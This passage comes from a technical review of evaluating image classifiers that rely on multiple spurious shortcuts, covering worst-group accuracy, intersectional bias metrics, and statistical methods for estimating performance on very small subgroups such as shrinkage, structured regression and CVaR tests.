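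The poor result for overall accuracy seems to contradict the Stylized Meta-Album experiment, where overall accuracy was competitive with WGA. The difference probably comes from the validation data. Mussard and colleagues balance the styles within each class, so a shortcut based on style lowers overall accuracy. CelebA's validation set has the natural mix, where the same kind of shortcut barely lowers it.

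Worst-class accuracy is much less noisy than worst-group accuracy because classes are larger than groups. CelebA's validation set has 3,056 blond people, but only 182 of them are men. Because those men make up 6% of their class, a setting that raises their accuracy by 10 points adds only 0.6 points to the class accuracy. A setting that raises accuracy on blond women by one point adds about 0.9 points, so it ranks higher.

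Later work also selects models without group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tried selecting by average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy, and uses worst-class accuracy when no group labels are available. Holstege and colleagues found that NeuronTune, a method that removes features linked to a model's mistakes, worked better when models were selected by the average of the class accuracies than by the method's own criterion.

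*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.3 ± 0.5% on Waterbirds when models are selected by mean validation accuracy, compared with 90.9 ± 0.3% for the standard method with group labels. The first version also lacks group labels in the data that guide its training, so the selection criterion explains at most part of the 1.6-point gap. The paper limits its conclusion to validation data that represent the test data.

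That condition becomes harder to meet with several biases. Adding bias attributes doesn't make the classes smaller, so worst-class accuracy stays precise. But if two independent attributes each conflict in 5% of a class, only 0.25% of its validation images conflict with both. A 10-point improvement on those images would raise the class accuracy by 0.025 points, too little to affect the choice of model.

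## Can the biases be checked one at a time, or the smallest groups left out?

Checking biases one at a time or leaving out the smallest groups gives larger groups and steadier scores. But a model can pass every single-attribute check and still fail when two biases conflict at once, and the smallest groups are often the ones with such conflicts.

### Scoring each attribute separately

With two classes, scoring each binary attribute separately gives only four groups per attribute, and adding attributes doesn't make any of them smaller.

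*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) checks seven attributes one at a time on the CelebA hair-colour task, which gives 28 overlapping groups instead of the 256 full combinations. Its method, PruSC, removes about half of a trained network's connections to make it rely less on shortcuts. For each attribute, the table shows ERM's worst group and PruSC's accuracy on that group.

| Attribute | ERM's worst group | Test images | ERM | PruSC |
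|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Blond men | 285 | 50.2% | 91.2% |
| Beard | Blond, with a beard | 64 | 37.5% | 92.2% |
| Heavy makeup | Not blond, with makeup | 9,186 | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| Lipstick | Not blond, with lipstick | 11,420 | 79.4% | 92.2% |
| Age | Not blond, young | 21,333 | 87.5% | 92.8% |
| Pale skin | Not blond, pale | 1,048 | 83.5% | 88.7% |
| Big nose | Not blond, without a big nose | – | 85.8% | 90.4% |

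Large groups make it possible to find real faults. PruSC scored only 81.4% on older people without blond hair, compared with 90.9% for ERM, and someone who checked only gender would have missed this gap. The group has 6,473 test images, so the standard error is about half a percentage point and chance can't explain the difference.

Even so, one group, blond people with beards, has just 64 images. PruSC gets 92.2% of them right and GroupDRO 85.9%, a difference of four images.

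The seven checks also overlap. If everyone with a beard is a man, the 64 bearded people are among the 285 blond men. ERM classified 143 of the 285 correctly, including 24 of the 64 with a beard (38%) and 119 of the 221 without one (54%). The 16-point difference has a standard error of about 7, so having a beard probably lowers accuracy beyond the effect of being a man, but this shows up only when the two attributes are crossed.

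*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* also reports accuracy one attribute at a time. On CelebA, the class is gender and the biases are lipstick and heavy makeup. The paper's method, GMBM, scored 94.5% on images that conflict on lipstick, compared with 89.1% for ERM, and 92.0% on those that conflict on makeup, compared with 84.7%. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the class is again gender and the biases are sports objects and kitchen objects. GMBM raised accuracy from 64.6% to 83.9% on images that conflict on sports objects, and from 67.4% to 83.4% on those that conflict on kitchen objects. These are large gains, but we can't infer from them how either model does on images that conflict on both attributes.

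### A failure that the separate scores hide

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images of one class, and the background and a nearby object each conflict in 5% of them, independently:

| Images | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 9,025 | 8,935 | 99.0% |
| Only the background conflicts | 475 | 437 | 92.0% |
| Only the object conflicts | 475 | 437 | 92.0% |
| Both conflict | 25 | 0 | 0% |
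| *All with a conflicting background* | *500* | *437* | *87.4%* |
| *All with a conflicting object* | *500* | *437* | *87.4%* |

The lowest single-attribute score is 87.4%, although the model gets every image wrong when both attributes conflict. Only 5% of the images with a conflicting background also have a conflicting object, so getting all of those wrong lowers the score by less than five points. With k independent attributes that each conflict in a share q of the images, the all-conflicting group makes up q^(k−1) of the images that conflict on any given attribute. For three attributes and q = 5%, that is one image in 400.

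A real model shows nearly the same pattern on UrbanCars. In Alavi's tests, ERM scored 98.5% on the training mix, 90.2% when only the background conflicted with the car, 88.4% when only the object did, and 37.1% when both did, the 61-point loss mentioned earlier. The 37.1% averages the two classes, and the WGA was 20.0%, so the other class must have scored about 54%. Alavi's test set has 125 images in each of the eight groups, far too many for chance to explain a gap this large.

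Whether separate scores would reveal the problem depends on the test set. With the training mix, ERM's accuracy would be 87.5% on all images with a conflicting background and 85.8% on all images with a conflicting object, which looks tolerable. In the balanced test set, half of the images with a conflicting background also have a conflicting object, and the two scores would be about 64% and 63%. The lower scores expose the failure, but a reader would probably conclude that the model can't cope with unusual backgrounds, when it handles them well as long as the object matches. Adding attributes dilutes the joint group in a balanced test set too. With five attributes, the images that conflict on all five make up a sixteenth of those that conflict on any given one.

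The losses don't add up because one shortcut can make up for another. In a simple linear model that Alavi analyses, the class-defining feature and each shortcut cast weighted votes. Give the true feature a weight of 1 and each of two shortcuts 0.8:

- If both shortcuts match, the total for the correct class is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.
- If one conflicts, the total is 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1, and the answer is still right.
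- If both conflict, the total is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the answer is wrong.

This model has perfect accuracy when either shortcut conflicts alone and zero accuracy when both do.

Editing images one shortcut at a time has the same weakness. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight artificial shortcuts, then randomised one shortcut at a time and counted how many predictions changed. In three of five runs this test detected no shortcuts, because the other seven kept the prediction the same. Measuring changes in the model's score for each class, rather than in its predictions, revealed all eight.

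Checking only one bias can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. Just Train Twice (JTT) retrains a model with extra weight on the images that an earlier version got wrong. On UrbanCars, it cut the background loss from 8.3 points to 1.2 but raised the object loss from 10.1 to 16.4.

Checking only one bias can also lead someone to reject a much better model. Alavi added a second shortcut, a watermark, to Waterbirds and then trained with randomly replaced backgrounds. Accuracy on images where only the watermark conflicts fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background no longer helped to offset the watermark. But the WGA over all combinations rose from 66.5% to 93.4%.

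Alavi recommends reporting every combination of conflicts. When there are too many combinations, crossing the attributes in pairs is a reasonable compromise. Seven attributes make 21 pairs with eight groups each. At q = 5%, the smallest group has a share of 0.125% regardless of the number of attributes. Checking pairs would reveal the failure on UrbanCars, but not a failure that occurs only when three conflicts are present at once.

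### Measuring bias over combinations

Another approach keeps the combinations but summarises them in a single number. Bias amplification is the extent to which a model exaggerates a correlation in its training data. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) extends it from single attributes to combinations. In imSitu, a set of photographs of activities, "unloading" and "indoors" each occur more often with men, but unloading something indoors, often laundry or dishes, occurs more often with women.

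For a combination of attributes m and a class y, let N(m, y) be the number of training images that have both. The training bias is

$$b_{\text{train}}(m,y)=\frac{N(m,y)}{\sum_{y'}N(m,y')},$$

and b_pred(m, y) is the same share calculated from the model's predictions on the test set. The shift is

$$\Delta(m,y)=\begin{cases} b_{\text{pred}}(m,y)-b_{\text{train}}(m,y) & \text{if } b_{\text{train}}(m,y)>1/|Y|,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

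where |Y| is the number of classes. Multi-attribute bias amplification is the sum of |Δ| over all combinations and classes, divided by the number of combinations. If 60% of the training images with some combination show women, and the model labels 75% of such test images "woman", that combination contributes 15 points.

A test on handwritten digits shows that checking attributes one at a time can miss bias in their combinations. Zhao and colleagues split the digits into two classes and coloured three corner pixels so that no single pixel was correlated with the class, but some pairs were. For two of the pairs, 80% of the training images belonged to one class. In the predictions, these shares rose to 92% and 99%. The single-attribute measures were all 0.0, while the joint measure was 9.2.

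Remedies for single attributes didn't reliably help with combinations. On COCO, a method that selects a less biased subset of the training images moved the single-attribute measure from −0.6 to 0.3, slightly closer to the ideal of zero, but the joint measure rose from 14.5 to 17.2.

Small samples inflate this metric, as they do other measures of disparity. Suppose a model predicts women for 60% of a large population, which is exactly the right share. Its measured share would still be off by an average of 1.7 points with 500 test images of a combination, and by about 17 points with five. Zhao and colleagues found that amplification grew with the number of attributes in a combination. Combinations of more attributes are rarer, so some of that growth may be noise. Their confidence intervals can't rule this out because they cover five training seeds on the same test images.

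### Dropping or down-weighting the rare combinations

*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* objects that the metric gives a combination seen a few times as much influence as one seen thousands of times, and offers two alternatives. The minimum-support version counts a pair (m, y) only if it occurs more than τ times in the training set. The weighted version multiplies each shift by the pair's share of all training counts. The results on COCO, with the variance of the shifts in brackets, were:

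| Method | Original metric | Minimum support | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8.55 (628.5) | 8.53 (96.3) | 8.84 |
| BAdd | 9.46 (634.8) | 3.53 (14.7) | 2.60 |
| GMBM | 7.88 (625.1) | 0.73 (1.7) | 0.35 |

The variance measures differences between combinations, not between repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues report the two separately. For one of their COCO models, the amplification was 21.9 ± 0.2 over five seeds, with a variance of 4.5 across combinations. They appear to scale the variance differently, so 4.5 would be about 450 in the table's units. GMBM's drop from 625.1 to 1.7 therefore shows that nearly all of the large shifts were in combinations that the threshold removed, not that its results became more repeatable.

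On COCO, the threshold also changes how BAdd ranks against ERM. BAdd amplifies bias more than ERM on the original metric, but less than half as much as ERM once the rare combinations are excluded. Whether BAdd helps on COCO therefore depends on τ, whose value the paper does not report. On CelebA, the threshold makes no difference, and BAdd scores worse than ERM.

We can work out roughly how much the threshold removed on COCO. ERM's mean hardly changed, so the excluded combinations must also have had a mean shift of about 8.6 points. No shift can exceed 100 points, so their mean square was at most 100 × 8.6 = 860. For the remaining combinations it was at most 96.3 + 8.53², or 169. To reach the original variance of 628.5, the excluded combinations must have made up at least

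$$\frac{628.5-169}{860-169}\approx 66\%$$

of the total. This assumes that the calculation averaged over the remaining combinations only. The printed formula instead counts the excluded ones as zeros, but then ERM's mean would have fallen by more than four points. So the "more reliable" score probably covers a third of the combinations or fewer.

Weighting groups by size avoids a sharp cut-off but has a similar effect. A combination that makes up 0.22% of the data, like the faces in MultiCelebA that conflict on both gender and age, can change the weighted average by at most 0.22 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing weights by where the model will be used, so that sports equipment counts for more in an athletics setting. This at least bases the weights on the consequences of errors rather than the make-up of the training set.

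In both versions, the metric compares test predictions with training proportions, which is a separate problem. On the two-colour digits with a 99% match in training, BAdd was far more accurate than ERM (69.5% against 25.5%) but had higher amplification (22.8 against 14.5). The colours in the test set are unrelated to the digit, so an accurate model's predictions have to depart from the training proportions, and this raises its amplification score.

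The paper therefore proposes a third metric, scaled bias amplification, which compares the predictions with the true labels in the test set. It weights each combination by roughly one over the square root of its number of test images. This gives rare combinations more influence, although the stated aim is to keep noisy estimates from dominating. A combination with 4 images gets ten times the weight of one with 400, and its measured share is about ten times as noisy. It therefore adds about a hundred times as much noise to the sum.

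### Whom does a threshold leave out?

When the groups are groups of people, Lum and colleagues warn that removing small ones by a rule of thumb may further marginalise people who are already marginalised, a harm that the variance doesn't measure. Their example is the Adult dataset, which has census records of 48,842 people. Some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one. In their test set, the oldest age band has about 15 people, or 0.1% of the total. A minimum group size of 50 would remove everyone in that band, whatever their race.

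Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, make the related objection that weighting groups by frequency gives the least influence to those that arguably matter most. They say merging similar groups can help in training, and in their experiments on Californian census data, the most detailed labels didn't always give the smallest gaps between groups. For evaluation, they recommend using the most detailed groups available and reporting error bars and the result for the larger group each belongs to.

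Keeping a group of three people in the metric does little to protect them, because accuracy measured on three examples is too imprecise. A model that is right on half of such people has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right and appearing perfect. The exact 95% interval for three out of three runs from 29% to 100%. A model that gets all three wrong could still be right on as many as 71% of such people, and a developer might make it worse for everyone else to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues set a minimum in one of their case studies, keeping only detailed Asian and Pacific Islander groups with at least 300 people, including 30 with each label.

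The reply justifies leaving a tiny group out of the minimum, but the paper should still mention that group. Otherwise, a reader who sees "WGA 85%" will assume that every group reached at least 85% accuracy, including any that were too small to measure.

The minimum-support rule counts training images, but the precision of a group's accuracy depends on its number of test images. UrbanCars has 10 training images in each of its smallest groups, so a training minimum of 50 would remove exactly the groups where both biases conflict. Yet Alavi has 125 test images of each, enough to establish that ERM fails on them. For WGA, the minimum should apply to the test count, and researchers should set it before they see any scores.

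Besides the group counts and intervals recommended earlier, a paper that leaves groups out should report:

- the minimum size, and the share of the test set and of the expected users that falls below it;
- every excluded group by name, with its number of correct answers, such as "2 of 3", instead of a bare percentage;
- the accuracy on all excluded examples together, and on the next larger group that contains each one;
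- the WGA and the ranking of the methods at two or three different minimums.

The pooled accuracy is useful even though it mixes different groups. Twenty groups of five images are too small to evaluate separately, but together they contain 100 images. If the model gets 50 of those right and 90% of everything else, something is wrong among the rare combinations, and the developers know where to collect more data. They may not need much, because a model that makes no mistakes on 29 new examples of a group rules out an accuracy below 90% for that group with 95% confidence.

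## Can an accuracy be estimated for groups too small to measure alone?

The accuracy of a group too small to measure alone can be estimated only by assuming something about how it relates to other groups. Six test images provide very little information about their group's accuracy, but thousands of images from related groups may help to predict it. If the assumption is wrong, the prediction can be badly wrong too. Some methods estimate something easier than a single small group's accuracy, such as how well the model does on the worst-served 5% of the population.

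### Shrinking small groups towards the rest

The simplest method, empirical Bayes, treats the true group accuracies as draws from a normal distribution. It estimates the mean μ and standard deviation τ of that distribution from all the groups, then moves each measured accuracy Â(g) towards the mean:

$$\tilde A(g)=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}_g^2}\,\big(\hat A(g)-\mu\big).$$

SE_g is the standard error of the group's measured accuracy. Suppose μ is 85% and τ is 5 points. The estimate for a group of 180 images is then 78% of the way from μ to the group's measured accuracy, while the estimate for a group of six is only 11% of the way. If the model gets three of those six right, the estimate is 81%, compared with a measured accuracy of 50%.

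Shrinking lowers the error on average, but the lowest shrunk estimate isn't a good estimate of WGA. If each estimate is the expected accuracy given the data, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \mathrm{Acc}(g)\,\big|\,\text{data}\big]\;\le\;\min_g\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(g)\,\big|\,\text{data}\big],$$

so the lowest shrunk estimate is too high on average, whereas the lowest plain average is too low.

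Structured regression, the method of Herlihy and colleagues, also uses what the groups have in common. It describes each group by a list of features φ_g: one for each attribute value (female, Hispanic, over 80), one for each full combination, and averages of other facts, such as earlier hospital visits. It then fits a linear formula for accuracy by minimising

$$\sum_g \frac{1}{\mathrm{SE}_g^2}\big(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\varphi_g-\hat A(g)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|.$$

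The first sum gives more weight to precisely measured groups. The second is the lasso penalty, which sets a coefficient to zero unless it improves the fit enough. With λ = 0, the estimates are the plain group averages, because every full combination has its own coefficient. With a very large λ, all groups get the same estimated accuracy. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. They estimate one common variance from all the groups because a variance estimate from a small group alone is unreliable. They also use a bootstrap designed for the lasso, because ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow for deliberately biased estimates.

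### Results for groups of at most 25

Herlihy and colleagues used the diabetes data mentioned earlier for their main test. They trained a model on a quarter of the hospital admissions to predict readmission within 30 days, and treated the other 73,988 as the whole population. They then drew 20 evaluation sets of 5,000 admissions from this population and estimated six metrics, including accuracy, for 32 combinations of race, age and gender. Almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

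Structured regression, empirical Bayes and an older shrinkage method, the James–Stein estimator, all had much smaller errors than the plain averages, and the improvement was largest in groups of at most 25. (The errors are shown only in charts, not as numbers.) The three methods performed similarly, though structured regression tended to be best on small groups and empirical Bayes was slightly better on large ones.

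The 95% intervals from structured regression contained the true value about 95% of the time and were up to 20% narrower on average than the intervals around plain averages. Narrowing the plain-average intervals by 20% would take about 56% more data. If that reduction applied equally to every group, structured regression with six patients would be about as precise as a plain average with nine, which is still very few.

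The coverage is also an average over the groups. With 32 groups, a method could miss the true value for the same group every time and still reach 97% coverage. Shrinkage is most likely to miss a group that is very different from the rest, and that may well be the worst group.

### When two conflicts do more damage than their sum

Suppose a test set has 2,000 images of one class, and the background and a nearby object each independently conflict in 5% of them. The model's true accuracy is 96% when neither conflicts, 88% when only the background does, 86% when only the object does and 78% when both do. Only five images have both conflicts, so their plain average accuracy has a standard error of 18.5 percentage points.

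Here the two effects are additive. A conflicting background lowers accuracy by 8 points and a conflicting object lowers it by 10, so we can predict the accuracy for images with both conflicts from the other three groups as 88 + 86 − 96 = 78%. This prediction uses no images with both conflicts, but its standard error is 4.9 points, about the same as if we had measured accuracy on 71 of them.

With real shortcuts, the same calculation fails. The table applies it to Alavi's ERM results on UrbanCars and to those of Kim and colleagues on MultiCelebA:

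| Attributes that conflict | UrbanCars | MultiCelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Only the background (UrbanCars) or gender (MultiCelebA) | 90.2% | 58.2% |
| Only the object or age | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Both, if the losses add up | 80.1% | 49.2% |
| Both, if the odds multiply | 51.6% | 17.4% |
| *Both, as measured* | *37.1%* | *19.0%* |

Adding the separate losses gives accuracy estimates that are 43 and 30 points too high, because the two conflicts together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. Statisticians call this an interaction.

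The prediction is much better if each conflict divides the odds of a correct answer instead of subtracting from the accuracy. On UrbanCars the odds are about 66 to 1 when neither attribute conflicts. A conflicting background divides them by about 7 and a conflicting object by about 9, so the predicted odds are roughly even when both conflict. This fits the earlier description of shortcuts as votes. An additive model of log-odds therefore looks like a better starting point than an additive model of accuracy, though its UrbanCars prediction is still 14 points too high and two datasets are too few to establish a rule.

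Structured regression isn't restricted to additive effects, because each full combination has its own coefficient. The penalty makes that coefficient hard to use for small groups, though. If the other coefficients stay fixed, it remains at zero until the measured accuracy differs from the rest of the formula by more than

$$\frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{SE}_g^2}{2}.$$

If all groups have the same variance, this threshold is inversely proportional to group size. A threshold of 1 point for a group of 250 becomes 10 points for a group of 25 and 50 points for a group of 5. Suppose the additive prediction is 80%. If the model gets 2 of 5 images right (40%), the estimate stays at 80%. If it gets 9 of 25 right (36%), the estimate falls to 46%.

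Herlihy and colleagues also test for interactions directly, by checking whether a formula fits significantly better with interaction terms than without them. They applied this test to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of Black and white men and women. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and after averaging the results for each speaker, they found significant effects of race and gender but no significant interaction, though they caution that an interaction may still exist.

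The tests can also give false alarms. In one artificial dataset, a group's results depended only on its average number of diagnoses, yet the test showed a strong interaction between age and race after allowing for diagnoses. One likely reason is that the formula used sample averages, which are imprecise for small groups.

Synthetic test data are another way to borrow information. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) reports that subgroup estimates from synthetic data had smaller worst-case errors than those from the real test set. But a generator trained on few examples of a combination has to rely on examples of other combinations, so this approach also depends on how the groups are related.

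### A different test for small groups

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, don't borrow from related groups. They test whether a model gives a group favourable decisions at a different rate from everyone else, and they change the test according to the amount of data. They count favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use an ordinary Wald test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian interval:

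1. Start from a flat prior, which adds one to each of the four counts.
2. Draw many sets of probabilities that are plausible given those counts.
3. Calculate the difference between the two rates for each draw, and take the middle 95% of the differences.

In both cases they report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

They applied the method to census records (Adult) and criminal risk assessments (COMPAS), using 20 random splits of each, and compared it with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points. The fixed threshold flagged small groups whose gaps could easily have been due to chance, and missed smaller but statistically clear gaps in large groups. For one Adult group of only two people, the Wald interval for the gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for so little data. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8.

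The exact cut-off mattered little between 10 and 1,000. Across all groups and splits of Adult, the method reported 1,097 violations with a cut-off of 30, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with every cut-off in that range. With a cut-off of one, where the method almost always uses the Wald test, it reported 1,159.

Some groups are too small for the test to detect a violation. If 90% of the population receives an unfavourable decision, a group whose members all receive one needs at least 35 members before the test can show that it is at a disadvantage.

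The same approach works for accuracy, with "correct" in place of "favourable", but a flat prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any data, can then mislead. Suppose a model is 99% accurate on many other images and gets a group's only image right. The 95% interval for the group's accuracy ends at 98.7%, which is below 99%, so the test classifies the group as worse served than the rest. Ferrara and colleagues also try priors based on the training data, which would help here, but a prior centred on the accuracy of other groups is another form of shrinkage.

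They also apply the 5% level to each group separately. COMPAS has six race categories, three age bands and two sexes, which form as many as 83 groups, counting single attributes, pairs and triples. Even if the model treated all of them equally, 83 tests at the 5% level would produce about four false alarms.

### Is every group good enough?

Himmelreich and colleagues propose testing whether every group reaches a sufficient accuracy c, rather than whether all groups are equal. They offer two versions that differ in the burden of proof. The "optimist" assumes that every group reaches c until the data show otherwise. The "pessimist" assumes that some group falls short until the data show that all of them reach c. Both use the bounds

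$$\hat A(g)\pm 1.64\,\mathrm{SE}_g.$$

The optimist rejects the model if any group's upper bound is below c, and the pessimist accepts it only if every group's lower bound is above c. The lowest upper bound and the lowest lower bound can also replace WGA as scores.

Suppose c is 80% and the model gets three of a group's five images right. The bounds are 24% and 96%, so the group passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. It passes the optimist's test only because five images are too few to rule out an accuracy of 80%, so a developer who relied on that test would have a reason not to collect more.

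Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this perverse incentive by training models on growing samples of standard fairness datasets. They found no sign of it, since both scores generally rose as the samples grew. But the models also had more training data each time, so the scores may have risen because the models improved. The experiment can't show what happens when an auditor collects more test data for an unchanged model.

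The pessimist's test also has a loophole if it uses the formula above. When the model gets all five images in a group right, the formula gives a lower bound of 100%, so the group passes whatever c is. An exact one-sided lower bound for that group is 55%. With exact bounds and c = 80%, a group needs at least 14 images to pass, even if the model gets all of them right.

Multiple testing affects the two versions differently. If 64 groups all have a true accuracy of exactly c, the optimist wrongly rejects the model about 96% of the time. A standard correction replaces 1.64 with 3.16, which makes it even easier for a small group to pass. The pessimist needs no correction, because a model with one bad group can pass only if that group passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the pessimist often fails good models. If each of 64 groups independently has a 90% chance of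 passing, all of them pass only about once in 850 tests.

### Why the worst group needs so much data

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that no test can remove this problem while the target remains the single worst group. The quantity tested is the largest gap between any group's score and the average over groups. With m equally common groups, any test that distinguishes a gap of zero from a gap of at least ε needs at least a constant times m/ε² random examples. Since k binary attributes define m = 2^k groups (not counting the class), this minimum doubles with each added attribute.

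For a gap of 10 points and an error rate of 1%, their bound requires about 33 examples per group. The total is 4,200 examples for seven attributes, 33,500 for ten and 34 million for twenty. These totals are minimums that assume groups of equal size, so a dataset in which some combinations of attributes are rare needs more.

They therefore change the target. Give each group a weight w_g, with the weights adding up to one, and let Δ(g) be its gap from the average. Instead of the largest gap, they use the average gap over the worst-treated groups that together have a weight of at most s:

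$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s=\frac{1}{s}\max_{Q:\;\sum_{g\in Q}w_g\le s}\;\sum_{g\in Q}w_g\,\Delta(g).$$

The name, conditional value-at-risk, comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

The test doesn't estimate the gap of any single group. It relies on the variance of the true scores across groups, V = Σ w_g Δ(g)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$V\ge s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_s^2,$$

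so if the CVaR is at least ε, the variance is at least sε². The test reports a disparity if its estimate of the variance exceeds half that amount.

Two images per group are enough to estimate this variance. A model gets both images from group g right with probability Acc(g)², so the fraction of groups where it gets both right estimates the average squared accuracy. Subtracting the square of the average accuracy gives V. With thousands of groups, this shows how much accuracy varies between them, although two images give almost no information about the accuracy of any one group.

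The number of examples needed depends on how the auditor finds these pairs. In a random sample, pairs from the same group start to appear when the sample size reaches about √m, for the same reason that two students in a class of 23 probably share a birthday. The requirement therefore still grows exponentially, but as 2^(k/2) instead of 2^k, so twenty attributes multiply it by about a thousand instead of a million. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that random sampling can't do better when the groups have equal weights.

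Only targeted sampling removes the growth. The auditor picks groups at random according to their weights and obtains two examples from each. The number of examples is then proportional to 1/(s²ε⁴), however many groups there are. But this guarantee has demanding conditions:

- The auditor must be able to find two examples of any group, including the rarest.
- No group's weight may exceed s or a small constant times ε⁴. For ε = 10 points, this means more than 10,000 groups.
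- For ε = 10 points and s = 10%, the formula gives a million examples, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

When Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate how many groups an auditor could handle with a given budget, they count a test as reliable if its error rate is below 45%, barely better than random guessing.

The new target can also miss a single bad group. Suppose 63 of 64 equally weighted groups have an accuracy of 90% and the last has 40%. The largest gap is 49 points. With s = 25%, the CVaR averages this gap with those of 15 good groups, which gives 3.8 points. Even when the test reports a disparity, it doesn't identify the groups responsible.

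### The worst 5% of the population

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, also average over a share s, but of the population rather than of weighted groups. Their measure is the highest average loss on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share s of the whole and is defined by chosen attributes Z. These can include continuous ones such as age or location. The procedure has four steps:

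1. Split the test data into parts, and set one part aside.
2. On the remaining parts, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the attributes.
3. In the part set aside, find the share s of examples with the highest predicted loss. Average the predictions for them, then correct the result by the average difference between their actual and predicted losses.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

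After the correction, the result is essentially the average actual loss on the examples the second model picked out. The method therefore closely resembles choosing the worst group on one half of a test set and scoring it on the other. With 2,000 test images and s = 5%, the estimate is based on about 100 images, regardless of the number of attributes.

If the second model fails to find the worst-served examples, the estimated loss will usually be too low. The guarantee for the confidence intervals therefore requires that the predictions become accurate quickly enough as the data grow, and that the expected loss varies smoothly across the population around the cut-off. A handful of binary attributes violates the smoothness condition, because every example in a group has the same expected loss. Li and colleagues give other error bounds that don't need smoothness, but these are proportional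 to 1/s, so they are very loose for small shares.

They tested the method on satellite photographs, where a model has to recognise 62 types of land use. Four models had accuracies of 59% to 61% on photographs from the same years as the training data. The one trained with invariant risk minimisation had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP had a much lower estimated loss on the worst subpopulations. That estimate used no later photographs, yet it correctly predicted which model would do best on them. On photographs from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was the most accurate overall (56%, compared with 51% to 53%) and in Africa, where all the models did worst (38%, compared with 31% to 33%).

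The method can't detect failures in groups much smaller than s. In the earlier example, a model is 92% accurate when only one attribute conflicts and always wrong when both do, which happens in 0.25% of images. With s = 5%, the worst subpopulation consists of those images and 19 times as many with one conflict. Its accuracy is 87.4%, the same as the single-attribute score that didn't reveal the failure earlier.

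*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) reduces the data requirement by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population. It then finds the group with the largest weighted gap. The paper cites earlier work showing that the number of examples needed by a closely related measure grows linearly instead of exponentially. But a group's weighted gap can't exceed its share of the population, so rare groups have little influence on the result. Himmelreich and colleagues object to this kind of weighting because it lowers the standard for small groups. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that some groups have too little data for a reliable evaluation.

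### What each method gives up

| Method | Assumes | Needs | Returns | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured regression (Herlihy and colleagues) | Groups with shared attributes have related accuracies | Larger related groups | Estimate and interval for each group | Unusual small groups look ordinary |
| Size-adaptive test (Ferrara and colleagues) | A suitable prior for small groups | Counts inside and outside each group | Interval and verdict for each group | Many small groups get no clear answer |
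| Sufficiency test (Himmelreich and colleagues) | An agreed minimum accuracy | For the pessimist at 80%, at least 14 images per group | Pass or fail, and a bound | Untested groups pass, or good models fail |
| CVaR test (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | The failure affects a sizeable share of the groups | About √m random examples, or pairs from chosen groups | Yes or no | Single bad groups, and the names of the groups |
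| Worst subpopulation (Li and colleagues) | The attributes predict the loss | Enough examples in the share s | Loss on the worst share, with an interval | Groups much smaller than s |

In the main experiments with several shortcuts, Alavi and the teams of Shrestha, Kim and Mussard use none of these methods and score each group by its plain average. The closest to these methods is the top-3 score that Mussard and colleagues use to choose models. With 64 equally weighted groups, it is the same kind of average as the CVaR over the worst 3/64 of the groups.

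UrbanCars would be a good dataset for trying structured regression on shortcuts, because Alavi's test set has 125 images in every group. One could hide all but five images in each group where both biases conflict, estimate the accuracy on those groups with two additive models, one of accuracy and one of log-odds, and compare both estimates with the 37.1% measured on the full set.
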